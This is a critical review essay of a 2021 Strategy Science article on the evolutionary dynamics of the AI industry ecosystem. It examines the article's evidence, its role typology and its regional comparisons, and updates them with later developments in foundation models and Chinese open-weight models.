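# Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon on the evolutionary dynamics of the AI ecosystem

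## What did the paper ask, and what is it based on?

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* is an article about how firms divide the work of making and using artificial intelligence (AI). Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon published it in 2021 in *Strategy Science*, a management journal. Michael Jacobides worked at London Business School, Stefano Brusoni at ETH Zurich, and François Candelon at the Henderson Institute, the in-house think tank of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They argue that a handful of large technology firms lead in AI because they use it heavily in their own products and sell the computing power that other companies' AI runs on. The article has no equations or statistical tests of its own.

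Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon mostly use "AI" to mean machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. They leave aside robotics and older rule-based systems. They wrote a year before ChatGPT came out, so their typical examples are search engines, shopping recommendations and image recognition.

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon ask two questions. The first is what AI is and who produces and consumes it. The second is how it changes firms and industries in China, the United States and the European Union, where they think most AI activity takes place.

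### The gap in earlier research

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon thought existing research covered either whole economies or single cases. Economists asked how AI would affect productivity and jobs across an economy, and whether it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one, such as electricity, that many sectors use and improve upon. The label matters to governments because it comes with an argument for public funding. Management scholars wrote about AI in radiology, media companies or marketing. Neither group showed which companies supply which others, or how each makes money. Jacobides and his colleagues cite a 2020 blog post in which Dhinakaran called the AI ecosystem "a MESS" and wondered why nobody could work out what AI companies really do.

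They think the omission causes practical problems. A government that promises to "support AI" might end up subsidizing the largest technology firms, their partners, ordinary businesses that buy ready-made AI, or developers of rival software tools. Without a map of the industry, it is hard to tell which of these a given subsidy would reach.

Jacobides and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first comprehensive and systematic analysis of this kind. That is true only of maps that show who depends on whom, which is what they wanted to know. Earlier the same year, Basole's *Visualizing the Evolution of the AI Ecosystem* (2021) had charted 15 segments of the AI industry from data on nearly 10,000 ventures and more than 31,000 funding rounds and exits. Basole followed money into and out of young companies, and it is difficult to work out dependencies from funding data.

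### Ideas from evolutionary economics

The article is part of an INFORMS special issue, *Evolutionary Approaches to Innovation, the Firm, and the Dynamics of Industries* (2021), and takes most of its vocabulary from evolutionary economics. That tradition starts from the observation that firms differ and keep differing, whereas in a simple textbook market competition pushes every firm towards the same best practice. Evolutionary economists think that firms know only part of what they need to know, build on what they have already learned, and change slowly. *Innovation and the Evolution of Industries* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reviews evidence that an efficient firm is likely to be efficient years later, and that the differences between firms do not shrink much when researchers look at narrower industries. It quotes the economists Griliches and Mairesse, who remarked that bakeries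 can differ from one another as much as the steel industry differs from the machinery industry.

If the evolutionary view is right, a company that buys AI cannot expect to get the same results from it as another buyer. A retailer with clean digital records and managers who already run experiments will get more out of the same software than one without them. This is also why Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon distrust studies that estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. Such studies tend to treat technology as whatever growth remains after counting labour and capital, which lumps together the firms whose differences the authors want to explain.

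Several more specialised ideas build on this one. A *national system of innovation* is the set of governments, universities, laboratories and firms that shape what a country invents. Later scholars narrowed the focus to the dealings between government, universities and industry, which they called the "triple helix". A *sectoral system of innovation* consists of the firms, research bodies and rules that share an industry's body of knowledge, as in pharmaceuticals, whichever country they are in.

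*Industry architecture*, a concept Jacobides helped develop, means the rules and roles that divide work among the firms in a sector. Whoever holds the pivotal role can usually take more of the profit. An *ecosystem* is a group of firms and communities whose products depend on one another, without one firm owning them all. A phone and its apps are a familiar example. The app makers are *complementors* because their products add value to someone else's, and the phone company is the *orchestrator* because it sets the terms on which they take part.

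Jacobides and colleagues call the older of these ideas the roots of evolutionary theory and the newer ones its branches, and they present AI partly as a case that shows how the branches grew. They apply each idea to a different part of the subject. For example, they use national systems to discuss the contrast between China and the West, and ecosystems to discuss the small firms that gather around Google. The paper is broad, but I would not call it a test of any of the ideas, because nothing they could have found about AI would have counted against one idea and in favour of another.

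### A description without a model

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon describe their study as a "history-friendly" account in *Online Appendix 1*, which sets out their methods. The phrase comes from Malerba and colleagues, who use it for a longer procedure in which a researcher reconstructs an industry's history, picks out the factors that seem to explain it, and builds those factors into a computer simulation. The simulation should roughly reproduce what happened, and should produce a distinctly different industry when the researcher removes one of the key assumptions.

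Jacobides and colleagues reconstruct the AI industry's history and name the factors that shaped it, but they do not simulate it. One of their central explanations is that some firms were able to keep and exploit their users' data, that this set off network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it), and that the same firms then spread into every stage of AI. In endnote 31 they call this a hypothesis and leave it for a new generation of history-friendly simulation models to explore. Such a model might simulate the industry twice, once with firms free to keep the data and once without that freedom, to see whether giants emerge both times.

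Stopping here is respectable by the standards of the field. In *Evolutionary Approaches to Innovation, the Firm, and the Dynamics of Industries*, the special issue's lead article, Cattani and Malerba (2021) want evolutionary scholars to keep combining case studies, statistics, informal theorising and formal models. *History-Friendly Modeling*, the article directly after this paper, also points out that simulation is still uncommon in business strategy research.

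### Interviews, projects and a survey

The article reports 37 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but lets the conversation move beyond it. The appendix reports 32, averaging an hour each. Neither document explains the difference, though it may come from the further interviews the team did when questions came up. Five interviews more or less would not change the conclusions, but the article quotes none of the people interviewed, so readers have little besides a list of names and positions by which to judge the interviews.

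That list covers 23 organisations and is made up largely of customers and advisers, although the article is about the power of suppliers. Thirteen are companies that use AI in another line of business, including H&M, DHL, Porsche, Walmart and the Spanish oil company Repsol. Only Google Cloud and Baidu are what the authors call AI giants, firms active at every stage from computing to finished applications. The list includes nobody from Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent or Nvidia, which led the market in AI chips, and no start-up that sells AI. Six informants come from BCG GAMMA, the consultancy's own data-science division.

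The likely reason is that many of the interviews were originally done for a different study. *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning* (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* co-written by Candelon, looked at how companies profit from using AI. Ransbotham and colleagues thank 15 people by name and post, and all 15 posts appear in the 2021 article's list of informants. According to the appendix, BCG had collected the interviews. If about half of them did come from the earlier report, those informants were mostly answering questions about adopting AI, and only incidentally about who supplies it.

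The same report provided the survey, which drew more than 3,000 respondents from 29 industries and 112 countries in spring 2020. Jacobides and colleagues compare China, North America and the EU using only about 300 firms, all with yearly revenue above $500 million. Of these, 65 are in the EU.

Some of those comparisons use executives' answers to stand in for the views of other people. In the survey, 86% of executives in China agreed that end users of AI generally trust its decisions, compared with 39% in the United States and Canada. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon present these numbers as shares of *users*, and say they are taking executives' views as proxies for those of their compatriots. In the appendix, they describe the 86% as a measure of "public trust". An executive's guess about the people who work with a company's software is some evidence about those people, but very weak evidence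 about the Chinese public.

The survey also showed that the likelihood of significant financial benefits from AI rises to 73% among companies that practise "organizational learning", in which people and machines continually correct each other. Managers reported both their companies' habits and gains, at a single point in time. A well-run company with money to spare may be good at both, so the figure shows an association, not what would happen if a company changed its habits.

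Staff of the Henderson Institute also reviewed the outcomes of over 30 of BCG's AI projects and spoke to senior GAMMA people and some of their main clients. This is probably the most unusual material in the study, since outsiders rarely see how such projects turn out. It is also the hardest to check. The projects are confidential, and although GAMMA was running more than 200 a year, the appendix does not explain how the staff chose which ones to review. Most of the article's diagrams have the same general credit, "BCG primary and secondary research; AI implementation projects including multiple interviews", so a reader cannot trace any part of a diagram to a particular conversation or client.

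The rest of the evidence comes from academic papers, consultancy reports and commercial databases of start-ups, and its quality varies. In the main text, a hyperscaler is a firm that runs very large data centres and rents out computing, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do. But the appendix, which counts hyperscalers by region, defines them as firms worth over $500 billion, which adds Apple, Facebook and Tesla. Its count of six for the United States, two for China and none for the EU is therefore a count of very valuable companies, and is weak evidence of who rents out computing.

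### BCG's interest, and what the evidence can carry

BCG supplied much of the data, employed one of the authors and had another, Jacobides, as an academic adviser. It also sells advice on AI. Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) indicates how large that business has since become, and BCG (2026) puts its AI and technology services together at over 40% of revenue. The share in 2021 was presumably smaller. The paper is open about these ties. Its appendix states both men's roles at BCG and warns that sources "may be inescapably biased, whether consciously or unconsciously". To address this, the authors compared reports, interviews and the few systematic studies until they agreed on a picture, but the comparison helps less when so many of the sources come through BCG.

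BCG's commercial interest matters most for the claim that AI pays off only for companies that reorganise themselves around it, which is close to a description of what a consultancy sells. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon appeal to "all consulting reports on AI" for this claim, but it also has some independent support from an academic study of job postings and company results by Babina and colleagues, who found that the gains went mainly to firms that were already strong. BCG has no obvious reason to invent the claim that Google and Amazon dominate the supply of AI.

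Much of the map also doesn't depend on the interviews. Anyone can confirm that Google runs a search engine, rents out computing and gives away TensorFlow, its software library for building AI models. A study like this is well suited to collecting such facts and showing that one firm occupies several positions at once, and it can suggest why that might be an advantage. Showing that the advantage *caused* the lead would take a comparison with firms or countries that lacked it, or at least the simulation that Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon left to others.

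Interviews also cannot establish how large the lead is. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon describe a few firms as dominant throughout the paper, but they do not measure those firms' shares of the AI market. In an endnote on cloud computing, they acknowledge that they have no details of "either market power or margin".

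## Who does what in AI, and how does it differ between countries?

### Three stages

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* divides making and using AI into three stages: enablement, production and consumption. To see how they connect, suppose a supermarket chain wants to predict how many boxes of strawberries each shop will sell tomorrow.

For Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, the *enablement* stage covers both the hardware and the data handling that the chain needs before anyone can build a forecast. The chain needs chips and storage, which it will probably rent over the internet from a cloud company. To make its data usable, somebody also has to put the sales records from different tills into one format and match them to prices, promotions and the weather.

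*Production* means building the forecasting model. Programmers choose a method and feed the program a few years of past sales, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions come close to what the shops sold. Then they test it on weeks that were not in that data. Hardly anyone writes all the code from scratch. A *library* such as Google's TensorFlow contains ready-made code for the common steps, and "no-code" services let staff who cannot program build a simple model.

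*Consumption* is the use of the model in a business. The forecast now sets each shop's order for the next morning, and the chain starts to earn from it by throwing away less fruit. Some of the computing can happen in the shop, which is called *edge* computing. For example, a camera that counts the boxes left on a shelf can process its own pictures, which is faster than sending them to a distant data centre.

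### The learning loop

By closing time, the tills show how many boxes each shop sold. The chain can compare that number with the forecast, add the day to its records and retrain the model. In this way, using AI also helps to produce it. Jacobides and colleagues think this *learning loop* makes AI unique among general-purpose technologies, since a steam engine or an electric motor does not improve with use.

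The exception they make for "learning-curve and application improvements" is a big one. People have always learned from using machines. Engineers who ran steam engines noticed what wasted coal and built better engines, and factory owners spent decades learning how to lay out a building around electric motors. With AI, use itself produces records that software can retrain on overnight, so much of the learning no longer depends on an engineer noticing something. The improved model can also reach every shop at once, whereas an old steam engine stayed much as it was. I think AI differs from earlier technologies in how fast and cheaply this happens, which is a weaker claim than saying AI is unique.

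The loop can also fail. If a shop sells out of strawberries by noon, its tills record only the boxes it sold, which may be far fewer than customers wanted. A model trained on that number will order too few again. The model's owner also needs the right to use the data. If the chain buys its forecasts from a supplier, the supplier may use the chain's sales data to improve the forecasts it sells to rival supermarkets. Jacobides and colleagues describe similar bargains, in which a company gives a larger one access to its data in return for cheaper technology.

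### Five roles

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon sort companies by how much of their AI they make themselves and by whether they sell AI or use it in their own business.

| | Sells AI to clients | Uses AI in its own business |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes most of its AI** | AI giants | AI giants |
| **Makes some and buys some** | AI creators | AI-powered operators |
| **Buys most of its AI** | AI traders/integrators | AI takers |

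An *AI giant*, such as Google or Alibaba, makes most of its own AI, uses it in products such as search or shopping, and also sells it. An *AI-powered operator* builds the AI that matters most to its business and buys the rest. Uber is one example. An *AI creator* uses the giants' basic tools to build AI for clients, as Accern does for financial companies. A *trader or integrator* resells or installs other people's AI without improving it, like a translation company that relies on Google Translate. An *AI taker* buys ready-made AI for its own use. A supermarket chain would be a taker if it subscribed to a forecasting service, and an operator if its own data scientists built the model.

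Jacobides and colleagues write that companies generally "fit neatly" into these categories, but some of their own examples do not. They class the Chinese insurer Ping An as an operator and say operators tend not to sell the AI they build, but they later praise Ping An's OneConnect, a fraud-detection service for other financial companies. They also class Facebook as an operator, although it developed PyTorch, a library other companies use to build AI. The roles probably work better for a single product than for a whole company.

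### Why firms gave away their tools

Like Facebook, Google and Microsoft gave away AI software (TensorFlow and CNTK, respectively), even though expensive engineers had written it and competitors could use it.

Jacobides and colleagues explain this mainly by how the owner benefits. A free library attracts programmers and academics, who add new methods and publish research that uses it. Google then has a better library and can hire people who already know how to use it. Models built with the library also need computing power, which Google rents out, and companies that want support can pay for a version called TensorFlow Enterprise. BCG estimated that AI created $5.7 billion of demand for cloud computing in 2020 and expected this to grow by 43% a year for three years, which would make it about $16.7 billion in 2023.

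The evidence for this explanation is thin. The authors cite Rock's *Engineering Value* (2019), which found that the value of AI companies jumped after Google released TensorFlow. This suggests that investors expected other companies to profit from the free tool, but it doesn't show that Google rented out more computing as a result. To show how far TensorFlow had spread, the authors also count 1,195 "premium contributors", but their regional numbers add up to 1,935. An endnote indicates that these people belonged to a certificate network, so they may not have contributed any code. Whichever total is right, fewer than a third were in North America.

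The cloud part of the explanation doesn't work for Facebook, which had no cloud business and could gain only better software and easier recruitment. It also fits Google only loosely, since programmers can run TensorFlow on Amazon's computers, and Google gets only a share of the extra demand for computing that its free library creates.

### The United States, China and the European Union

The authors think the three regions differ mostly in how technology firms deal with incumbents, meaning the companies already established in an industry.

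Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon see new technology firms in the United States pushing incumbents aside with the help of plentiful venture capital (investment in risky young companies). The two sometimes work together, as when Google's sister company Waymo joined Fiat Chrysler to develop self-driving cars, but less often than in China. Walmart does not fit this account well, because it is an old retailer that they list among the traditional companies with an AI "powerhouse" of their own.

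In China, the government assigned fields to particular firms. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, and within two months the government published a national AI plan. The government chose Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging, SenseTime in facial recognition and iFlytek in voice. By 2019 it had chosen 15 companies and was asking them to help established companies, especially small ones, use AI. In return, the technology firms got data and new markets. Candelon, Jacobides and colleagues (2021) predicted in a summary for *Fortune*, *China’s business ‘ecosystems’ are helping it win the global A.I. race*, that this arrangement would help Chinese businesses race ahead.

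The EU had no technology giants of its own, so industrial firms built alliances. Siemens ran competitions to find good AI companies and added their products to MindSphere, its platform for industrial data. Renault set up Software République with Atos, Dassault Systèmes, STMicroelectronics and Thales to work on transport. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon point out that firms like these had little experience of running an ecosystem.

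This comparison rests on little evidence. The appendix lists only "Interviews" as the source for the relations between technology firms and incumbents, and Baidu is the only Chinese company among the listed informants. The European companies listed are established ones, which would naturally describe AI as led by established companies.

The article and its appendix also differ on the role of the US government. In the article, the government leaves firms to act on their own, but in the appendix it is "dedicated to drive the development of AI", with large amounts of funding and direct purchases. The appendix's entry for China is almost the same. If the appendix is right, the two governments differed less in how much they supported AI than in how closely they directed it.

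Even the number of start-ups is uncertain. The appendix lists 7,154 AI start-ups in the United States and Canada, 3,844 in the EU and 827 in China, based on Crunchbase data. In *Fortune*, Candelon and colleagues put the Chinese number above 1,100. Crunchbase may miss many Chinese companies.

### What executives said about trust

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon also use the 2020 survey to argue that attitudes to AI differ between the regions. In the EU, 45% of executives agreed that end users generally trust AI's decisions, compared with 39% in the United States and Canada and 86% in China. The samples included 65 firms in the EU, 128 in North America and 114 in China.

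If these were random samples, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for North America and 12 for the EU. The difference between those two regions could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and China is far too wide to be explained that way.

The gap may still be weak evidence of a difference in trust. Between 80% and 90% of Chinese respondents agreed with each of the eight statements that the authors report. For example, 90% agreed that their firm understood the cost of developing AI, compared with 50% in North America and 54% in the EU. All eight statements were favourable to AI or to the firm's handling of it. Chinese executives might have been better informed and more enthusiastic, but they might also have been more inclined to agree with any survey statement. The authors could have checked by including some unfavourable statements.

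The executives were answering for end users, and the authors made a broader claim each time they repeated the result, calling it "public trust" in the appendix and evidence about "consumers in China" in *Fortune*. The appendix also reports that 86–88% of Chinese users understand AI, but those are the percentages for the statements about trust and business results. The percentages for the two statements about understanding were 85% and 80%.

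### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia fit

Three of the companies that matter most in 2026 fit the map badly. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to *foundation models*, large models that a developer trains once at high cost and customers then adapt to many uses. Their best models are closed. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a working paper for a US congressional commission on China, explains that customers can reach a closed model only through the developer's own app or an approved connection for their software.

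OpenAI and Anthropic make their own models and sell them, so they belong in the top left of the table. But Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon reserved that row for giants, which also own the computing and have large businesses, such as search, that AI improves. "Creator" is the nearest alternative, but a creator gets its basic AI from the giants, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make basic AI for other companies to build on. The two companies are hard to place because the table treats AI as one thing that a firm either makes or buys, when a company can make an entire model and still rent the computers it runs on. A more useful table would classify firms by computing and models separately.

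Jacobides and colleagues came close to predicting this business. They expected a few firms to train the large models and everyone else to adapt them, but thought those few would be firms that already owned libraries and platforms.

OpenAI may be becoming more like a giant. It has its own consumer product, ChatGPT, and has become involved in data centres. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported in August that OpenAI's head of data centres was leaving.

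The table covers only production and consumption, so it leaves out Nvidia, which Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021) listed under enablement with the other chip makers. Nvidia has since moved into production as well. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing AI models, found that Nvidia had become the strongest contributor among the large technology firms.

Nvidia's reason is probably much like Google's for giving away TensorFlow. Free models encourage people to build more AI, which takes more chips. The logic is stronger for Nvidia because most models on Hugging Face work best on its chips, so it can expect much of the extra demand.

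### Did Chinese firms keep their tools to themselves?

Jacobides and colleagues write that Chinese firms develop libraries for others but, unlike American ones, "do not give them away for free". Their examples are Baidu's PaddlePaddle, Alibaba's Platform for AI and Tencent's TI, which customers pay for by subscription.

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon are wrong to suggest that PaddlePaddle was only for academics. Baidu (2016) announced on 1 September 2016 that it would publish the library on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of that month. It chose an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying. Intel wrote in a case study that the release gave full access to "developers and businesses of all sizes". Baidu had first written the software for its own engineers, who used it for advertising, search and translation. The mistake is surprising because the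 paper lists a director of Baidu's deep learning platform among its informants.

They may have compared different kinds of product. Alibaba's and Tencent's platforms are services that run on those companies' computers, so their American equivalent is something like TensorFlow Enterprise, which also costs money. In *Fortune*, Candelon and colleagues said only that giving tools away was "much more limited in China", though they still used PaddlePaddle as an example. The Chinese state was supporting PaddlePaddle, which is a free library. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches First Industrial Platform for AI Innovation and Application* (2021), the city had chosen it by February of that year as its platform for AI in industry and planned to develop it as open-source software.

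By 2026, Chinese firms were giving away *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, on a larger scale than anyone else. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models had made up 41% of its downloads over the past year, ahead of American ones. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, reported in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) that people and programs downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.05 billion times from Hugging Face in 2026. Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million.

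Download counts exaggerate use because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, but other measures also show Chinese models ahead. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 models that developers have built on Qwen, compared with 82,506 built on Google's models. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in one week of October on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. American models processed 19 trillion. Chu writes for a state-run newspaper, and OpenRouter's numbers leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

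Chinese firms were not always this open. Baidu published no models on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its widely admired R1 model. Although Baidu gave away its library early, it released its models late, so the authors were partly right, when they wrote, that Chinese firms were more guarded with their models.

Luong gives several reasons for the change. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese firms can buy, which pushes them towards cheaper methods. The Chinese government supports open models, and Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. Prices are lower as a result. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on a combined set of tests. The best closed American models were still slightly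 ahead when Luong wrote in March.

The government's choice of firms explains less of this than one would expect from the 2021 account. The government picked Alibaba as one of five firms in 2017, but for smart cities. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023.

Open-weight models also change the learning loop. If a factory downloads Qwen and runs it on its own computers, Alibaba does not see what the factory asks or whether the answers were good. Luong argues that a loop still exists, because wide adoption speeds up improvement, which leads to more adoption. That is closer to what happened with TensorFlow, where outside programmers improved the product, than to a search engine that learns from every click. Luong also expects a second loop, in which AI in Chinese factories produces industrial data that improve later models. That would require the factories to share their data with the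 companies that build the models.

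## Why does the paper say a few firms lead, and has that held?

### How using AI turned into a lead

*The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* begins its explanation with the businesses that large technology firms already had. Amazon sells more if it can guess what a shopper wants, and people keep using Google if its search results are good. Both companies therefore had a reason to pay for AI research before any outside customer wanted to buy AI. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon think this is why AI avoided the underinvestment that economists fear with general-purpose technologies.

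These firms could also afford the up-front costs. A company has to build a data centre or train a model before it earns anything from it, and the cost per user falls as more people use it. Jacobides and colleagues put the cost of a large data centre at $1 billion to $3 billion, and quote an estimate that training one language model may have cost $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft built computing capacity for themselves and later rented it out, which spread the cost over more users.

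Data can help a large firm enter new businesses because the firm can reuse it. For example, what Google learns from searches may help it choose adverts to show beside a video. But Jacobides and colleagues doubt that this advantage extends very far. They found no AI firm that would clearly gain from entering every business that uses AI, and note that Babina and colleagues found no statistical link between investing in AI and moving into new industries. Facebook's dating service did poorly, and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

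A leading firm uses its profits to hire more researchers and buy start-ups, including some that might have become competitors. Complementors build products on the leader's software and computers, on terms that often let the leader see their data. Jacobides and colleagues call such a leader a "kingpin" because it helps its whole sector grow while shifting profits towards itself.

If this cycle were as strong as Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon sometimes suggest, newcomers would have little chance. They write of "quasi-insurmountable obstacles to competition", but also that the entry of newcomers seems "assured". Both could be true if most newcomers become complementors. Their own example of Snowflake is harder to explain this way, since it became a market leader in a data-management business that Amazon had dominated.

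### Mark I, Mark II and Mark IIa

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described two ways industries innovate. In the first, which later scholars call *Mark I*, small new firms bring in new ideas, grow large and then lose out to the next newcomers. In the second, *Mark II*, large firms do the innovating. Which pattern an industry follows depends on how many opportunities the technology offers, what kind of knowledge it needs, how much new work builds on old, and *appropriability*, meaning how far a firm can keep the gains from its own innovation or data. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon think appropriability mattered most in AI.

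Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon propose a variant, *Mark IIa*, in which large firms still lead but renew themselves by working with many smaller partners and buying some companies outright, as Google did with DeepMind. Sometimes the acquired company's researchers join the buyer too. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google in 2013 and moved there with two of his graduate students.

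Mark IIa includes both start-ups that sell themselves to Google, which stop being possible competitors, and partners that rent Google's computers, which can grow into competitors. Finding out which is more common would require counting acquisitions and following the companies that stayed independent. Jacobides and colleagues have no such count, and they say in an endnote that one would be useful. They do report that Google, Microsoft and Amazon accounted for about 14% of the money invested in AI up to 2018, so other investors provided most of it.

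### Was Google inevitable?

Jacobides and colleagues ask whether another Google would have emerged if Google had never existed. They think technology alone did not determine the outcome. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, chose advertising, although in 1998 they had worried that it gave a search engine mixed incentives and had written that it was "crucial to have a competitive search engine that is transparent" and academic.

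Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon argue that this choice succeeded because Google could collect and exploit its users' data. The United States had no clear rules against this, and neither did the EU before its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In China, it was culturally and politically acceptable. The data then set off the network effects that made the giants possible. Under stricter rules, the same search technology might have supported a different kind of company.

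The EU is a problem for this argument. According to Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, it also had loose rules before the GDPR, but it produced no technology giant. Loose rules may have been necessary for a company like Google to emerge, but they were not enough, and the plentiful venture capital in the United States may explain more of the difference.

It is also unclear how much search advertising needed personal data to begin with. An advertiser can place an advert beside a search for running shoes without knowing anything else about the person who typed it. Brin and Page clearly saw an alternative in 1998, but an academic search engine would have needed somebody to pay for its computers as the web grew.

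### Did companies take over AI research?

Jacobides and colleagues write that "corporate departments are publishing more papers than scholars". Their evidence is the investor Gleb Chuvpilo's ranking of organisations by papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019. Chuvpilo gave each paper one point and divided it among organisations according to their share of the authors.

The scores in ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019) do not support the claim. Google came first with 167.3 points, but Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley came next, with a combined 273.8. The top 20 universities and public institutes scored 706.8 in total, and the top 20 companies scored 376.5. Google alone earned 44% of the companies' points. Amazon came 32nd, just behind the Technion in Israel, so a company could be very large in cloud computing without publishing much. Companies may do a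 good deal of secret research, as Jacobides and colleagues believe, but a count of published papers cannot show it.

They also write that between 2014 and 2018 Google and DeepMind hired 23 tenured or tenure-track AI professors, Amazon hired 17 and Microsoft hired 12. They cite no source, but the numbers almost certainly come from an early version of *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* by Gofman and Jin (2022), which covers North American universities from 2004 to 2018. Metz (2019) reported counts of 23, 17 and 13 from that study in the *New York Times*. VentureBeat (2020) gave a total of 52 for the same companies in 2004–2018, which is the sum of 23, 17 and 12. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon therefore seem to have reported fifteen years of hiring as five. The 2022 version of the study gives counts of 22, 16 and 12.

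The mistake exaggerates the pace of hiring, though probably not by much, because most of the departures came late in the period. Metz reports 26 departures from 2004 to 2009 and 41 in 2018 alone. The AI Index (2021), a yearly collection of AI statistics, shows departures falling from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019.

Of the 211 professors who left fully or partly for industry, 62 founded their own start-ups, more than the 50 who joined Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The other 99 went to other companies, including banks.

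Even so, Gofman and Jin found some support for the idea that hiring professors holds back future competitors. When a university's loss of tenured AI professors was one standard deviation higher, the students who graduated four to six years later included nearly 5% fewer future founders of AI start-ups, and their start-ups raised about 20% less early funding. Start-ups in other parts of information technology showed no such effect, which makes a general decline at those universities a less likely explanation. But *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) reports no measurable effect when the university hired a replacement with similar credentials.

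A company that employs researchers also gains some say over what they publish. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) gives the example of Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in December 2020 after a disagreement about a paper on the risks of large language models.

### How much does more data help?

To show that firms with more data get better or cheaper models, Jacobides and colleagues cite Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's *loss*, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When only the amount of data limits the model, the loss follows the formula

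L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

where D is the amount of text and D_c is a constant. Ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80, so the loss falls by about 20%. If a model starts with a loss of 100 on an arbitrary scale, the formula gives:

| Amount of text | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 80.4 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 64.6 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 51.9 | 12.7 |

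The first improvement takes 9 extra units of text and the last takes 900. A company with ten times as much data as its competitor would have a better model, and that could matter a great deal if all customers choose the best one. But the competitor's model can still be fairly close in quality.

The formula may even overstate how much extra text helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. If the floor were 50 in this example, and the rest of the loss shrank at the same rate, ten times as much text would lower the total by only about 10%. A company with more data also needs more computing power, because its model must be large enough to use the extra text.

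Kaplan and colleagues also used data that anyone could collect, the text of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their results are therefore little help in judging the advantage of owning private records, such as Amazon's record of what its customers bought. Private records may be worth more than the table suggests, because a competitor cannot download them, or less, because they are useful for fewer tasks.

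User data may also matter less in generative AI than in search. In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbot conversations are too complex for a developer to build a system that improves itself as efficiently as a search engine does. They think this could change as products rely more on customers' own data. Three of the four authors had advised Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI, so they have a stake in the question.

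### Models became more competitive

By the paper's 2021 reasoning, Google should have led in generative AI. As Asoni and colleagues point out, it owned DeepMind, had its own cloud business and consumer products, and had helped to invent the transformer, the design on which large language models are based. Yet OpenAI, which had no search engine or cloud business, released ChatGPT in November 2022 and had a hundred million users within two months. OpenAI could build on the transformer because Google had published the design. In this case, that mattered more than whether firms could keep their data to themselves, which Jacobides and colleagues had paid most attention to.

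OpenAI did not stay far ahead for long either. By autumn 2024, several other developers had models that matched or beat its GPT-4 on a common test of general knowledge. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of the 47 offered the best quality available at some price, up from two developers three years earlier. The eight included established technology firms and newer AI companies from the United States and China. A model usually remained the best at its price for only a few months.

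Prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, after adjusting for quality. That alone does not prove strong competition, since better chips and software would lower even a monopolist's cost of running models. The frequent changes of leader are better evidence. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few firms hold most of it, and finds reliable market shares hard to obtain. The bill for a task can also rise while prices fall, because AI agents process far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

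This part of the industry looks more like Mark I than Mark IIa. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large without any of the giants buying them, and investors have kept funding newcomers. In 2025, start-ups founded by the former OpenAI executives Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever were reportedly raising money at valuations in the tens of billions of dollars. Researchers can leave a large company, so employing them is a less durable advantage than owning data centres.

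### Computing remained concentrated

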